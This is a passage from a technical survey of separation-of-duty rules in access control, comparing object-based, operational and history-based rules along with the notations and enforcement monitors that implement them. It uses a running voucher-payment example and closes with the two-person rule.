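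Chadwick and colleagues say that keeping entries too long affects only performance. Deleting them too early is much worse. If the voucher company named approval as the last step, the system would delete the entries for V1 before anyone issued the check, and Ann could then issue it on a voucher she had prepared. Anyone who can delete entries by hand can cause the same problem, so the designers proposed a separate role for that job, though they had not yet built it. They had built the rest of the scheme into PERMIS, an existing access control system, but expected that version to scale poorly because it rebuilt the record from its audit logs every time it started, so they planned to move the record to a database.

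The scheme also depends on recognizing the same person in every session. An ordinary role-based system can decide a request from the active roles alone, but this scheme also needs to know who performed each past action. Some login services give a user a different identifier for each session, although administrators can configure at least one of these services to pass on a permanent identifier. A user with separate identities from two organizations is a harder case, because they appear in the record as two people unless someone has linked the identities beforehand.

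## Object-based, operational and history-based separation

Nash and Poland wrote a rule about the invoice instead of the officers' roles, so that purchasing officers could enter some invoices and verify others, but never enter and verify the same one. Simon and Zurko compared this rule with one based on everything a person's roles would allow, found both too restrictive, and proposed a third that combines them.

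The same notation works for all three. Let the history $H$ be a set of triples $(u, a, o)$, each meaning that user $u$ has performed action $a$ on object $o$. Let $T$ be the set of actions that make up the task, which for a payment is {prepare, approve, issue}. The actions that $u$ has already performed on $o$ are then

$$\text{did}(u,o) = \{\,a : (u,a,o) \in H\,\}.$$

The notation assumes that somebody has matched every login to its user. Each rule applies in addition to the ordinary requirement that $u$ has permission for the action.

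### The three definitions

Under *object-based separation*, nobody may act twice on the same object. Nash and Poland's wording is that a user may carry out a transaction on an item if he "has executed no other transaction upon that data item". In Simon and Zurko's version, the software refuses a request $(u,a,o)$ whenever

$$\text{did}(u,o) \neq \varnothing.$$

*Operational separation*, which Simon and Zurko credit to David Ferraiolo, Janet Cugini and Richard Kuhn, lets people hold several roles as long as nobody's roles together cover a whole business task. If $\text{acts}(u)$ is the set of actions that $u$'s roles permit, the condition is

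$$\forall u: \quad \text{acts}(u) \not\supseteq T.$$

The condition doesn't refer to the history, so the software can check it when an administrator assigns a role. Simon and Zurko list the rule among the dynamic ones, but in this form it is the same as Kuhn's safety condition for static separation.

Other authors use the name "operational separation" for different rules. According to Simon and Zurko, the original formal definition only stopped any single role from containing the whole task. Its informal description assumed that nobody held two of the roles. Jansen marks permissions as mutually exclusive and lets no user have two of them. If the company marked preparing, approving and issuing this way, its clerk role would break the rule because it includes both preparing and issuing. Jansen left operational separation out of his list of core features, partly because its definitions were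 inconsistent.

*History-based separation* is Simon and Zurko's own proposal. People may hold roles that cover the whole task, but nobody may perform all of its actions on the same object. The software refuses a request $(u,a,o)$ if

$$\text{did}(u,o) \cup \{a\} \supseteq T.$$

Simon and Zurko point out that Sandhu had already given examples of such policies without using the term. In *On the formal definition of separation-of-duty policies and their composition*, Gligor, Gavrila and Ferraiolo later defined many kinds of separation rules within a formal model of role-based access control.

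### Eight requests on two vouchers

Suppose Ann is a clerk who also works as a supervisor, Bob is a supervisor, and Carol is a clerk. Under operational separation Ann can't have both roles, because together they cover all of $T$, so she is only a clerk in that column. Under the other two rules she has both. Each rule has its own history, which contains only the requests the software allowed under it. Correcting a voucher counts as preparing it again, and for now nothing checks that the steps happen in the right order.

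| | Request | Object-based | Operational | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann prepares V1 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | Ann corrects the amount on V1 | Refuse: she has acted on V1 | Allow | Allow |
| 3 | Ann approves V1 | Refuse: she has acted on V1 | Refuse: she is not a supervisor | Allow: two of the three actions |
| 4 | Bob approves V1 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 5 | Ann issues the check on V1 | Refuse: she has acted on V1 | Allow | Refuse: she would have done all three |
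| 6 | Carol prepares V2 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 7 | Ann approves V2 | Allow | Refuse: she is not a supervisor | Allow |
| 8 | Carol issues the check on V2 | Refuse: she has acted on V2 | Allow | Allow: two of the three actions |

Sandhu's rule requires a different person for each step, so it would block Ann from approving or paying V1 and Carol from paying V2. It would allow everything else, including Ann's correction, because Sandhu wants people to be able to redo the latest step. None of the three columns matches these results.

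### Ann's correction

Object-based separation comes closest, and its only error is that it blocks Ann's correction. She typed $9,400 for a $4,900 invoice and noticed straight away. Carol could correct the amount, but then she would have acted on V1 too. Once Bob approved it, none of the company's three people could issue the check, so they would have to void V1 and start again.

Nash and Poland's own mechanism avoids this. They attach a label to each object with a space for every type of transaction. The space holds either the name of the user who carried out that transaction or a marker meaning "not yet executed" or "not permitted". The software refuses a user whose name already stands against a *different* type of transaction, so the condition for refusal becomes

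$$\text{did}(u,o) \setminus \{a\} \neq \varnothing.$$

Ann's name is recorded on V1 only for preparing it, so this check doesn't stop her from preparing it again. The software would still refuse her approval and both checks, which is the pattern Sandhu's rule gives. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr, in *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties*, also formalize the rule as a ban on two different operations.

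The label also handles a more dangerous kind of correction. Suppose Ann prepares V1 for $4,900, Bob approves it, and Ann then "corrects" it to $9,400. If a rule let her edit her own voucher and left Bob's approval in place, she could steal the difference. Nash and Poland prevent this by resetting the steps that a change has invalidated to "not yet executed", so Bob would have to approve the new amount.

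A weaker form of object-based separation also permits corrections. In Simon and Zurko's worked examples, a person may act on the same object repeatedly in one restricted role, but may not act on it in two. Schaad and Moffett state this version formally in *A Framework for Organisational Control Principles*. This version would allow Ann's correction but not her approval of V1. However, it would also let both clerks issue checks on vouchers they had prepared, because preparing and issuing belong to the same role.

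If the company applied the object-based rule to its bank account, each clerk could debit the account only once. Sandhu notes that this would paralyze the organization, since an account may have hundreds of entries but the organization employs only a few dozen clerks. He therefore applies the rule mainly to short-lived objects such as vouchers, and allows changes to the account only as a side effect of processing such an object. For the account itself, he separates only the steps that happen once, so the supervisor who opens it may not also close it.

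### Ann's approval of V2

Ann has had nothing to do with V2 when she tries to approve it, and a second supervisor would be useful. Operational separation still stops her, because it depends on her roles, not on what she has done. The company could instead make her only a supervisor, but then she couldn't prepare vouchers. Simon and Zurko object that the rule stops one person from performing all the actions of a task even when each action is on a different object.

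Like the static policy with $k=2$, the rule lets both clerks issue checks on vouchers they prepared. Jansen's stricter version would prevent this, but it would also stop the clerks from swapping tasks between vouchers.

### Two steps out of three

History-based separation permits Ann's correction and her approval of V2, as Simon and Zurko intended. It also lets her approve V1, which she prepared herself. If Bob had not looked at V1, Carol would be the only other person involved, and if she pays whatever a supervisor has approved, Ann could steal without an accomplice. No one else would check Ann's typing either, unless Carol compared the voucher with the invoice before paying.

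Simon and Zurko illustrate their rule with a purchase order that one person creates and another approves. The example doesn't show the rule's weakness, which is that it only stops one person from doing every step of a task. In a two-step task, that is enough to ensure that different people do each step. But one person could do two steps of a three-step task, or nine steps of a ten-step task.

Jansen mentions a more general limit, under which a user may perform only $m$ of the $n$ actions on an object. The software refuses a request if

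$$|\,\text{did}(u,o) \cup \{a\}\,| > m.$$

Setting $m = 1$ gives the rule in Nash and Poland's label, and $m = n-1$ gives history-based separation. If nobody can skip a step, a limit of $m$ guarantees at least $\lceil n/m \rceil$ people, where the brackets mean rounding up:

| Task | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher, three steps | 3 people | 2 people | no separation |
| Purchase, four steps | 4 people | 2 people | 2 people |

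No value of $m$ sets the minimum for the purchase at exactly three people, the number Li and colleagues suggested. They think requiring a different user for each of the four steps may be too restrictive, since the person who places the order could reasonably record the invoice as well. But with $m=2$, two people could divide the purchase between them. A limit on each person's actions doesn't express the policy, so the software would have to count the people who have taken part.

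A count also treats every pair of steps alike. Letting one person prepare V1 and issue its check is less dangerous if Bob examines the voucher in between, but letting one person prepare and approve it removes that examination. A company that cares about this difference should specify which steps one person may combine.

### Why the software needs a history

Most systems already have roles, but Mossakowski and colleagues prove that roles alone cannot enforce the object-based rule if people must otherwise be free to take any step on any object and the system has fewer roles than permissions. The second condition holds in any practical system.

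The three actions on the two vouchers make six separate permissions. With five roles or fewer, some role must include two of them. If both concern the same voucher, such as preparing and approving V1, anyone who activates the role can do both. The two permissions may instead concern different vouchers, such as approving V1 and approving V2. The policy allows Ann to prepare V2 and approve V1, but to approve V1 she has to activate the shared role, which also lets her approve V2, the voucher she prepared.

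Mossakowski and colleagues therefore add a record of executed operations to the role-based model.

Simon and Zurko's three-dimensional history table, or matrix, is such a record, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. After the eight requests, the matrix under history-based separation looks like this, with one slice for each voucher:

| | V1: prepare | V1: approve | V1: issue | V2: prepare | V2: approve | V2: issue |
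|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To decide a request, the software reads one person's three entries for one voucher. Under object-based separation, it refuses if any entry is already 1. Under history-based separation, it refuses if the request would turn the last 0 into a 1. Ann's entries for V1 are 1, 1, 0, so she can't issue that check, but she can issue one on V2. The matrix generalizes a simpler one in Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, which records only which user has accessed which object. That record is used to prevent an analyst who has seen one company's data from seeing a competitor's.

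A matrix of zeros and ones doesn't record how many times someone performed an action, or in what order the actions happened. Ann prepared V1 twice, but the entry is still 1. If her correction had come after Bob's approval, it would not have changed the matrix, so the software couldn't detect from the matrix that Bob had approved a different amount. It would need either timestamps or a reset like Nash and Poland's.

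The software also needs a way to link related records. If the accounting program stores the voucher and the check as separate objects and examines each object's history separately, Ann can prepare the voucher and issue the check without the program detecting a conflict. Simon and Zurko allow for this by applying history-based separation to "the same target or collection of targets". In Sandhu's example, a supervisor who opened an account should not approve checks drawn on it, even though the account and the checks have separate histories.

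### Changing the name on a step

Enforcing the history strictly can delay honest work. Suppose both clerks are at lunch and Bob, who may also do a clerk's work, prepares V1. He is the only supervisor on duty, but he can't approve V1 because he prepared it. Nash and Poland would let Carol rerun the preparation when she returns, without changing any data. Her name would replace Bob's on the label, and he could then approve the voucher. They compare this to crossing out one person's signature on a document and having someone else sign and take over the responsibility that the signature implies.

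Sandhu observes that rerunning a step takes some effort, whereas signing again does not. He would also let the system keep the data and change only the recorded name, preserving the original record in an audit trail. This is practical, but it makes it easy to record one person's work as the work of two. If Carol reads the voucher and the invoice before she accepts responsibility, a second person has read Bob's figures. But if she signs without reading them because her supervisor asked her to, Bob has prepared and approved V1 alone, even though the current history lists two people. An auditor would need the original record to notice this.

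### Steps that must come in order

Under operational separation, the software blocks Ann's approval of V2, and nobody else approves the voucher. The software still lets Carol issue the check, because issuing is part of her job, so she has prepared and paid a voucher that no supervisor has seen. History-based separation has the same gap. If Ann had never tried to approve V2, Carol could still have paid it, because she would have skipped a step and done only two of the three actions, which is within the limit.

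Simon and Zurko therefore distinguish two kinds of actions. Actions are *order-dependent* if one must come before another, as when a clerk must fill in a voucher before a supervisor approves it. They are *order-independent* if all of them must happen but can happen in any order. If large payments need approval from two supervisors, Bob and Dana, either can approve first. A single policy can contain both kinds, since both approvals must still come after the clerk fills in the voucher and before the check is issued.

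The history matrix is enough to enforce this sequence. When Carol asks to issue the check on a large payment, the software looks for a 1 against preparing and for approvals by two different supervisors. It doesn't need a record of when each happened, because it would have refused an approval that came before the preparation. In Simon and Zurko's own example, the second approval requires a separate shipping step, so that nobody treats an order with one approval as complete. They let anyone on either team ship the order, including the person who created it, because three people have already taken part. By the same reasoning, a clerk could issue the check on her own voucher if issuing were a formality, but not if the company relied on whoever issues it to catch false vouchers.

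Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, argues that separation rules should not specify the order of steps. He reasons that no sensible financial program would issue a check that nobody had prepared, so the program can enforce the sequence and the rule can be much simpler. He treats a constraint as a list of "bad" sets of events, where the events in a set must not all occur. Under history-based separation, the bad set for Ann and V1 consists of Ann preparing, approving and issuing V1, and the software has to prevent whichever of these would come last. Mossakowski and colleagues instead put the sequence into the policy, using a logic that can refer to earlier and later steps.

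Crampton's rules are easier to write and read, and many accounting programs enforce the sequence of a payment. But the separation then depends on the program enforcing that sequence, and the person writing the rule may never have examined its code. If an update lets clerks pay urgent vouchers before approval, Carol can prepare and pay V2 without completing any bad set. The software would report no violation, even though Carol had made the payment alone.

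## How constraints on a sequence of actions are written and enforced

Crampton's rules leave the order of the steps to the accounting program. An older notation, the transaction control expression, specifies the order, the roles and the need for different people together, and attaches them to the voucher itself. Sandhu introduced it in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (1988), and the voucher example comes from his fuller 1990 account.

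### An expression that turns into a history

A new voucher starts with three lines:

```
prepare • clerk;
approve • supervisor;
issue • clerk;
```

Each line names an action and the role that may perform it, and the semicolons mean that the actions must happen in this order. There is no symbol for separation, because Sandhu makes it the default that a different person performs each action. Whenever someone performs an action, the software replaces the role on that line with the person's name. V1 goes through these stages:

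| New voucher | After Ann prepares it | After Bob approves it | After Carol issues the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| prepare • clerk | prepare • Ann | prepare • Ann | prepare • Ann |
| approve • supervisor | approve • supervisor | approve • Bob | approve • Bob |
| issue • clerk | issue • clerk | issue • clerk | issue • Carol |

In Sandhu's words, the expression "begins as a constraint and ends as a complete history".

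Suppose Ann asks to issue the check after Bob has approved V1. The software rejects her request because her name is already recorded next to "prepare", even though issuing is the next action and she is a clerk. Carol can issue the check because her name doesn't appear yet. The expression also prevents payment without a supervisor's approval. Until Bob approves V1, the next line is "approve • supervisor", so the software rejects anyone's request to issue the check.

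The software decides all this by reading only the voucher and the list of who holds which role. Sandhu took the idea of storing the history in the voucher from paper forms, which carry their own signatures, whereas a database typically keeps a record in one place and its history in a separate audit trail. Storing the history this way adds little overhead because an object like a voucher rarely goes through more than a dozen steps. Clark and Wilson had thought that rules that vary from voucher to voucher were so difficult to enforce that official security criteria should make them optional at most. Sandhu replied that enforcing them was not terribly difficult, but needed a suitable mechanism.

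### Votes and repeated signatures

Some steps need more than one person. Ammann and Sandhu (1992), in *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights*, explain how the 1988 notation handles this with weighted votes. If the company wants three supervisors to approve a large payment, or a manager and one supervisor, the middle line becomes

```
3: approve • manager=2, supervisor=1;
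```

The voucher moves on once it has at least three votes, which the approvers may cast in any order. Two managers are enough, since each has two votes. Because the threshold is a number of votes, a "3" guarantees only two approvers. If someone later raised a manager's weight to 3, one manager could approve the payment alone, even though the threshold at the start of the line would still be 3.

The votes can also let one role do another's work. If the last line reads "1: issue • clerk=1, supervisor=1", Bob can issue a check when both clerks are at lunch, provided that he hasn't already acted on that voucher. Sandhu thought it would be more convenient to state once, for the whole system, that supervisors may do clerks' work.

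Sometimes a company wants the same person to perform two of the steps. In one of Ammann and Sandhu's examples, a project leader requests a purchase, a clerk prepares the order, a manager approves it, and the same project leader then has to agree to the result. Under the default rule, a different project leader would have to agree. Ammann and Sandhu mark both of the project leader's lines with "#x", so the software requires the same name on each.

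### Objects that outlive their history

A bank account can't carry its whole history in this way, because nobody knows how many entries it will have. Its expression is

```
create • supervisor;
{ debit • clerk + credit • clerk };
close • supervisor;
```

The braces mean repetition, and the plus sign means a choice at each repetition. Sandhu calls an object *persistent* if its expression contains repetition and *transient* if it doesn't. For a persistent object, the software fills in names only on the lines that don't repeat. If Bob opens the account, the first line becomes "create • Bob", and another supervisor, such as Dana, has to close the account. The middle line stays as it is through hundreds of debits.

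Only the vouchers record which clerks were responsible for each debit. This keeps the account's record short, but separation of duty on debits can be no stronger than the expression on the voucher. It also requires that nobody can change the account by another route, so Sandhu relies on well-formed transactions, as Clark and Wilson did.

### Replacing a name

Carol can take over responsibility for a voucher that Bob prepared, so that Bob can approve it. Sandhu calls this *substitution of attribution*. In this notation, the software only has to change "prepare • Bob" to "prepare • Carol" and copy the old line to the audit trail.

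Sandhu allows this only for the most recent step. He also wants systems to support two alternatives. Carol can redo the step, which requires the system to keep the information needed to undo it until someone completes the next step. Or the company can void V1 and start again. Starting again is tolerable for a voucher, but not for a task whose earlier steps took another department a week.

Later decisions depend only on the current expression, so the original name in the audit trail has no effect on what Bob may do. A cautious company could make the software treat both names as used, but that would defeat the purpose of the substitution, which is to let Bob approve the voucher.

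### Languages for constraints on roles

Transaction control expressions belong to individual objects. Other researchers wrote languages for constraints on a whole role-based system. Ahn and Sandhu published theirs as RSL99 and then extended it as RCL 2000. Static separation looks like this in both versions:

$$|\,\text{roles}(OE(U)) \cap OE(CR)\,| \leq 1.$$

$U$ is the set of users, and $CR$ is a collection of sets of conflicting roles, such as {clerk, supervisor}. $OE$ stands for "one element" and picks an arbitrary member of a set. The constraint means that each user can have at most one role from each set of conflicting roles. If Ann is both a clerk and a supervisor, she has two roles from the same set, which breaks the constraint.

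The same statement in ordinary logic is

$$\forall u \in U,\ \forall cr \in CR: \quad |\,\text{roles}(u) \cap cr\,| \leq 1.$$

The function $OE$ lets people write rules without the phrases "for all $u$" and "for all $cr$", which accumulate in longer rules. Ahn and Sandhu, in *Role-Based Authorization Constraints Specification*, proved that every expression in RCL 2000 can be translated into a restricted form of first-order logic and back. They argue that useful constraints have too many variations to list, so researchers should stop trying and instead provide a language for writing new ones.

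One constraint they found this way deals with people who might easily collude, such as the brothers John and Jack. The company lists them as conflicting users and adds the condition

$$|\,\text{user}(OE(CR)) \cap OE(CU)\,| \leq 1,$$

where $CU$ is the collection of sets of conflicting users and $\text{user}(cr)$ means everyone who has any role in the set $cr$. Ahn and Sandhu's reason for the rule is that fraud is easier if the brothers have *different* conflicting roles. But the formula also stops both of them from being clerks, since each would then have a role in {clerk, supervisor}. That happens to suit the voucher company, where one clerk prepares a voucher and another pays it, but it would be needlessly strict for a pair of roles that each cover a single step.

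RSL99 defines a user as a human being. RCL 2000 defines a user as "a human being or an autonomous agent" but keeps RSL99's constraints on users. A program can therefore be one of the two users that a constraint requires, but RCL 2000 doesn't specify what would make two programs different users.

RCL 2000 also cannot refer to the past. Its functions describe the system at present, so it can express which roles Ann holds or has switched on, but not whether she prepared V1. Ahn and Sandhu say the language would need extending with time or state to express such rules.

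### Adding the past

Gligor and colleagues had already taken past actions into account in 1998, when they defined static, simple dynamic, object-based, operational and history-based forms of separation of duty and worked out how these properties relate to each other. For example, a company that satisfies the object-based rule also satisfies the history-based one, because if nobody may perform two different actions on a voucher, nobody can perform all three.

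Gligor and colleagues also used a simple criterion to examine whether policies can be composed, since two reasonable policies may conflict. For example, a treasurer might want the clerk who prepared a voucher to issue its check as well, so that the supplier deals with one person, while the auditor insists on the object-based rule. The company could follow either policy alone, but if it adopted both, it could never pay a voucher. They concluded that administering separation policies in practice requires new methods and tools, even in applications that already support roles.

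Their definitions are hard to read because they describe the history as a sequence of system states and refer to those states explicitly. Mossakowski and colleagues looked for something simpler after proving that the standard role-based model cannot express the object-based rule. Their first extension adds a single relation, $\text{exec}(s, a, o)$, which means that session $s$ performs action $a$ on object $o$ at some past, present or future time. This relation is enough to define the object-based and history-based rules, but it can't express the order of actions. The extension also describes which histories are acceptable without specifying whom to refuse at a given moment.

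Their second extension uses temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always from now on" and "at some time in the past" to ordinary logic. With $\Box$ for "always from now on", the object-based rule becomes roughly

$$\Box\big(\,\text{exec}(u,a,o) \rightarrow \Box\,\neg\,\text{auth}(u,b,o)\,\big) \qquad \text{for } a \neq b.$$

Under this rule, once user $u$ performs action $a$ on object $o$, $u$ is from then on not authorized to perform any other action $b$ on it. When Ann prepares V1, she loses her authorization to approve it or issue its check but keeps her authorization for V2. A second kind of rule requires that certain actions have already happened. Nobody is authorized to verify an invoice unless somebody has already entered it, or to approve its payment unless somebody has verified it. Together, the two kinds of rule constrain Nash and Poland's invoices as Sandhu's three lines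 constrain vouchers. They take longer to write than Sandhu's lines, but standard proof tools exist for temporal logic, and Mossakowski and colleagues planned to use one to check whether enforcement programs obey such policies.

### Saying who must take part without naming the steps

All these rules require their author to know the steps of the task. Li and Wang, in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, point out that the person with authority to set policy often doesn't. A security officer may know that two managers must be involved in releasing a confidential document, but not how the archive retrieves it. For such officers, Li and Wang designed an algebra whose terms describe groups of people:

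| Term | Groups that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| $\text{Clerk}$ | One clerk |
| $\neg\{\text{Ann}\}$ | One person other than Ann |
| $\text{Clerk} \sqcap \text{Supervisor}$ | One person who has both roles |
| $\text{Clerk} \sqcup \text{Supervisor}$ | One person who has either role |
| $\text{Clerk} \otimes \text{Supervisor}$ | A clerk and a supervisor, who must be different people |
| $\text{Clerk} \odot \text{Supervisor}$ | A clerk and a supervisor, who may be the same person |
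| $\text{Clerk}^+$ | One or more people, all of them clerks |

A group satisfies a term only if every member is needed for some part of it, so three people don't satisfy $\text{Clerk} \otimes \text{Supervisor}$. This is less convenient than letting extra people join, but it lets the officer distinguish meanings that are ambiguous in English. "The task requires two accountants" could mean two accountants and nobody else, which is $\text{Accountant} \otimes \text{Accountant}$. It could mean two accountants plus anyone who wants to help, for which the officer adds $\odot\ \text{All}^+$. Or it could mean two or more people, all of them accountants, which is $\text{Accountant} \otimes \text{Accountant}^+$.

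A static check on permissions can enforce only policies that allow extra people, because adding someone to a group never takes away the group's ability to complete the task. Other policies must be enforced while the task runs. Li and Wang do this by tracking the set of people who have acted so far and, before each step, checking whether that set plus the requester could still grow into a group that satisfies the term by the time the task ends.

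Take the term $\text{Clerk} \otimes \text{Clerk} \otimes \text{Supervisor}$ for V1, and suppose again that Ann is both a clerk and a supervisor, Bob is a supervisor and Carol is a clerk:

| Request | People involved if allowed | Steps left afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann prepares V1 | Ann | 2 | Allow: Bob and Carol can still join |
| Ann approves V1 | Ann | 1 | Refuse: one more step can add only one more person |
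| Bob approves V1 | Ann, Bob | 1 | Allow: Carol can still join |
| Ann issues the check | Ann, Bob | 0 | Refuse: the term needs three people |
| Carol issues the check | Ann, Bob, Carol | 0 | Allow: the group satisfies the term |

The term gives the same result as Sandhu's expression without mentioning preparing, approving or issuing, because the number of steps equals the number of people. With a looser term, leaving out the steps becomes a weakness. Suppose the policy is $\text{Clerk} \otimes \text{Supervisor}$ and Bob may also do a clerk's work. Ann prepares V1 and approves it herself, and Bob issues the check. The group {Ann, Bob} satisfies the term, with Ann as the clerk and Bob as the supervisor, even though Ann, the only supervisor who approved V1, also prepared it.

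So a designer usually has to turn the officer's term into steps. In Li and Wang's example, releasing a document to a business partner originally takes four steps, none of which involves a manager. The policy is $(\text{Manager} \otimes \text{Manager}) \odot \text{All}^+$. The designer adds two approval steps before anyone retrieves the document and requires a different manager for each. Any group that completes the new sequence satisfies the policy.

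### Enforcing a term while people change jobs

Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2011) enforce such terms directly in *Dynamic Enforcement of Abstract Separation of Duty Constraints*. Li and Wang's definition doesn't link the people in a group to the steps they performed, so the paper redefines satisfaction for *traces*, which are sequences of events such as "Ann prepares V1". A trace can also contain administrative events, such as "Ann becomes a supervisor".

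Their model has three components that run side by side: the workflow, which knows which step comes next; the role system, which knows who may perform it; and a separation monitor, which tracks whether the people involved can still satisfy the term. A step can happen only if all three components accept it. Suppose Ann is only a clerk when she prepares V1, and the company then makes her a supervisor. She asks to approve V1:

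1. The workflow accepts, because approval is the next step.
2. The role system accepts, because Ann is now a supervisor.
3. The monitor refuses, because the one remaining step can't bring the number of people up to three.

This closes the gap that static separation leaves when an employee changes jobs. Basin and colleagues cite promotions, acquisitions and job cuts as major sources of fraud, and say that earlier work on enforcement assumed nobody's authorizations would change during a task. They proved that every workflow completed under their monitor satisfies its term.

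In their implementation, the monitor is a separate service that the workflow software queries, so a company can change a separation policy without rewriting the workflow. This adds some communication. In general, deciding whether a workflow can still finish in accordance with its term is NP-complete, so it can be very slow in the worst case. They found the running time acceptable for workflows of the size that companies use, and tested the system on a hospital's procedure for dispensing experimental and very expensive drugs.

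A constraint can leave a task with nobody allowed to finish it. For example, if Carol prepares V2 and Ann approves it, Sandhu's rule leaves no clerk who may issue the check. *Obstruction-free Authorization Enforcement* (Basin, Burri and Karjoth, 2011) addresses this problem.

In *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*, Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri write constraints as a logic program and use it to compute possible assignments of people to steps before the work begins. Their example is a tax refund: one clerk prepares the check, two managers approve it, a third manager collects their decisions, and a second clerk issues or voids it. If an office has only two managers, the program can detect the shortage before the first clerk starts. It recomputes the assignments if something unexpected happens, such as a step being abandoned. Crampton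 doubted that computing all the valid assignments would scale to large applications.

### The enforcement loop

Apart from the planning, systems that enforce these rules go through the same four stages for each request:

1. **Intercept.** A monitor receives the request before it has any effect.
2. **Look up.** The monitor finds out who is asking and what they and others have already done to the object.
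3. **Decide.** It compares the request with the rule.
4. **Record.** If it allows the action, it adds the action to the history.

The designs differ mostly in what they look up. Sandhu's software reads the voucher, whereas Simon and Zurko's reads a table of past actions. Crampton expected that searching a record of all previous activity would be too slow in a large system, so he proposed working out the consequences of each action in advance. His monitor keeps a blacklist for each user, which contains the actions that the user's own past now rules out. Under the object-based rule, Ann's blacklist changes like this:

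| Event | Decision | Ann's blacklist afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ann prepares V1 | Allow | approve V1, issue V1 |
| Bob approves V1 | Allow | approve V1, issue V1 |
| Ann asks to issue the check on V1 | Refuse | approve V1, issue V1 |
| Carol issues the check on V1 | Allow | empty |

Once Carol has paid V1, nobody can do anything more to it, so the monitor deletes the entries and the list stays short.

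The blacklist method works only for rules about pairs of actions. History-based separation lets Ann do any two of the three actions on V1. After she prepares it, she may still approve it or issue its check, but not both, so neither action belongs on the blacklist yet. Blacklisting both would enforce the object-based rule instead. Crampton thought it might be possible to store the remaining actions as a group, cross off each one that Ann performs, and refuse the last.

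A blacklist also contains only the information needed to enforce the current rules. If the company adds a rule on Monday, it would need a full history to find out who would have broken that rule the week before.

### Missing records

Suppose the log server was down when Ann prepared V1, so the history doesn't include that action. When she asks to issue the check, the monitor searches for her name, doesn't find it and allows the request. It raises no alert, because the history would look the same if she had never worked on V1.

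Separation rules are vulnerable to missing records because they depend on something being absent. Ammann and Sandhu point out that most earlier models of access control allow an action only if the person has a certain right, and that Saltzer and Schroeder had made this a basic principle of protection. Such a model can't express "Ann has not prepared this voucher", so Ammann and Sandhu had to extend one with tests for absence. Rules about order and rules that require the same person twice depend on something being present. If the record of Bob's approval goes missing, Carol can't issue the check, which is annoying, but somebody will notice the problem.

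The effect of losing a record therefore depends on how the system stores a voucher's progress and the names of the people who did each step. In Sandhu's expression, the name "Ann" on the first line shows both that someone has prepared V1 and who it was. If the software loses the name, the line goes back to "prepare • clerk" and the voucher can't move forward. Ammann and Sandhu's implementation puts one mark on the voucher to show its progress and another against the employee to show who did the work. If the system loses only the second mark, the voucher still looks prepared and Ann can issue the check. A database that keeps a voucher's status in one table and the names in a separate log has the same weakness. The simplest protection is to refuse any action that the monitor can't record.

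### Two requests at once

Even a complete history can be out of date for a fraction of a second. Suppose a large payment needs approval from two different supervisors, and Bob clicks "approve" in two windows at the same moment:

| Moment | First window | Second window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor finds no approval by Bob | Monitor finds no approval by Bob |
| 2 | Monitor allows the request | Monitor allows the request |
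| 3 | Monitor adds one vote | Monitor adds one vote |

The payment now has two votes, both from Bob. Each decision was correct given the history the monitor had read. Ammann and Sandhu describe a similar danger, in which two clerks each issue a check on the same voucher at the same time and the company pays twice.

Their remedy is to make the check and the update a single *atomic* operation, so no other request can come between the two. They also split each step into a beginning and an end. When Carol begins to issue the payment check, the command that gives her the right to do so also removes the mark showing that V1 is ready for payment. If a second clerk tries a moment later, the monitor refuses because the mark is gone. A working system would also need a way to restore the mark if Carol's computer crashed before she finished.

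Enforcing these constraints is harder when several computers keep copies of the history, because one computer's copy may not yet include an action that another computer has just allowed. The company has to either send all requests about a voucher to one place or make the copies agree before each decision, and both slow down the work.

### Wrong identities

The monitor can compare only the identities it receives. Sandhu considered correct identities critical and complained that commercial products of the time, such as IBM's RACF, did not guarantee them. Ammann and Sandhu add that when the system records a supervisor's approval, there must be assurance that the supervisor, and not "some malicious party", gave the instruction.

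The monitor can count one person as two, as it does when Ann enrolls again as Anna. It can also count several people as one if the company installs a payment application that passes on everyone's requests under its own login. The history of V1 then begins with "prepare • payment-app", and when Bob tries to approve the voucher, the monitor refuses because the same user has already acted on it. To get the payments out, an administrator may exempt that login from the rule. The monitor then allows every voucher that comes through the application, including one that Ann has prepared, approved and paid herself.

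## The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in the same act. Separation of duty gives different steps to different people, but each person still carries out their step alone, as Bob does when he approves V1. If the company applied the two-person rule to approvals, Bob and a second supervisor, Dana, would both have to approve V1 before Carol could pay it.

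Neither rule implies the other. Ann, Bob and Carol satisfy Sandhu's rule but not the two-person rule, because each works alone. If Ann and Bob instead did all three steps together, they would satisfy the two-person rule at every step but break Sandhu's rule at the second.

### Presence, keys and confirmation

The strictest form of the rule is joint presence, in which two people watch each other work. The U.S. Air Force (2020) applies it to nuclear weapons as the "two-person concept" and marks out no-lone zones, where nobody may be alone. A team needs at least two people who have passed a personnel reliability program, are trained for the work and can promptly detect an incorrect act. A guard who controls entry to a zone can't form a team with somebody inside it, and two people with only interim certification can't form one either. Personnel must report a violation whenever someone has had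 the opportunity to tamper with a weapon while alone, even if no tampering occurred.

The stated aim has become more modest. In the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), it was to make sure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an incorrect act. In the 2020 instruction, it is to minimize and detect opportunities for a lone individual to perform one.

In a second form, the act needs two keys or signatures, as with a bank vault that has two locks or a company check that two executives must sign. The two people do the same thing, and neither key or signature is enough alone. They don't have to be in the same room unless the mechanism requires it.

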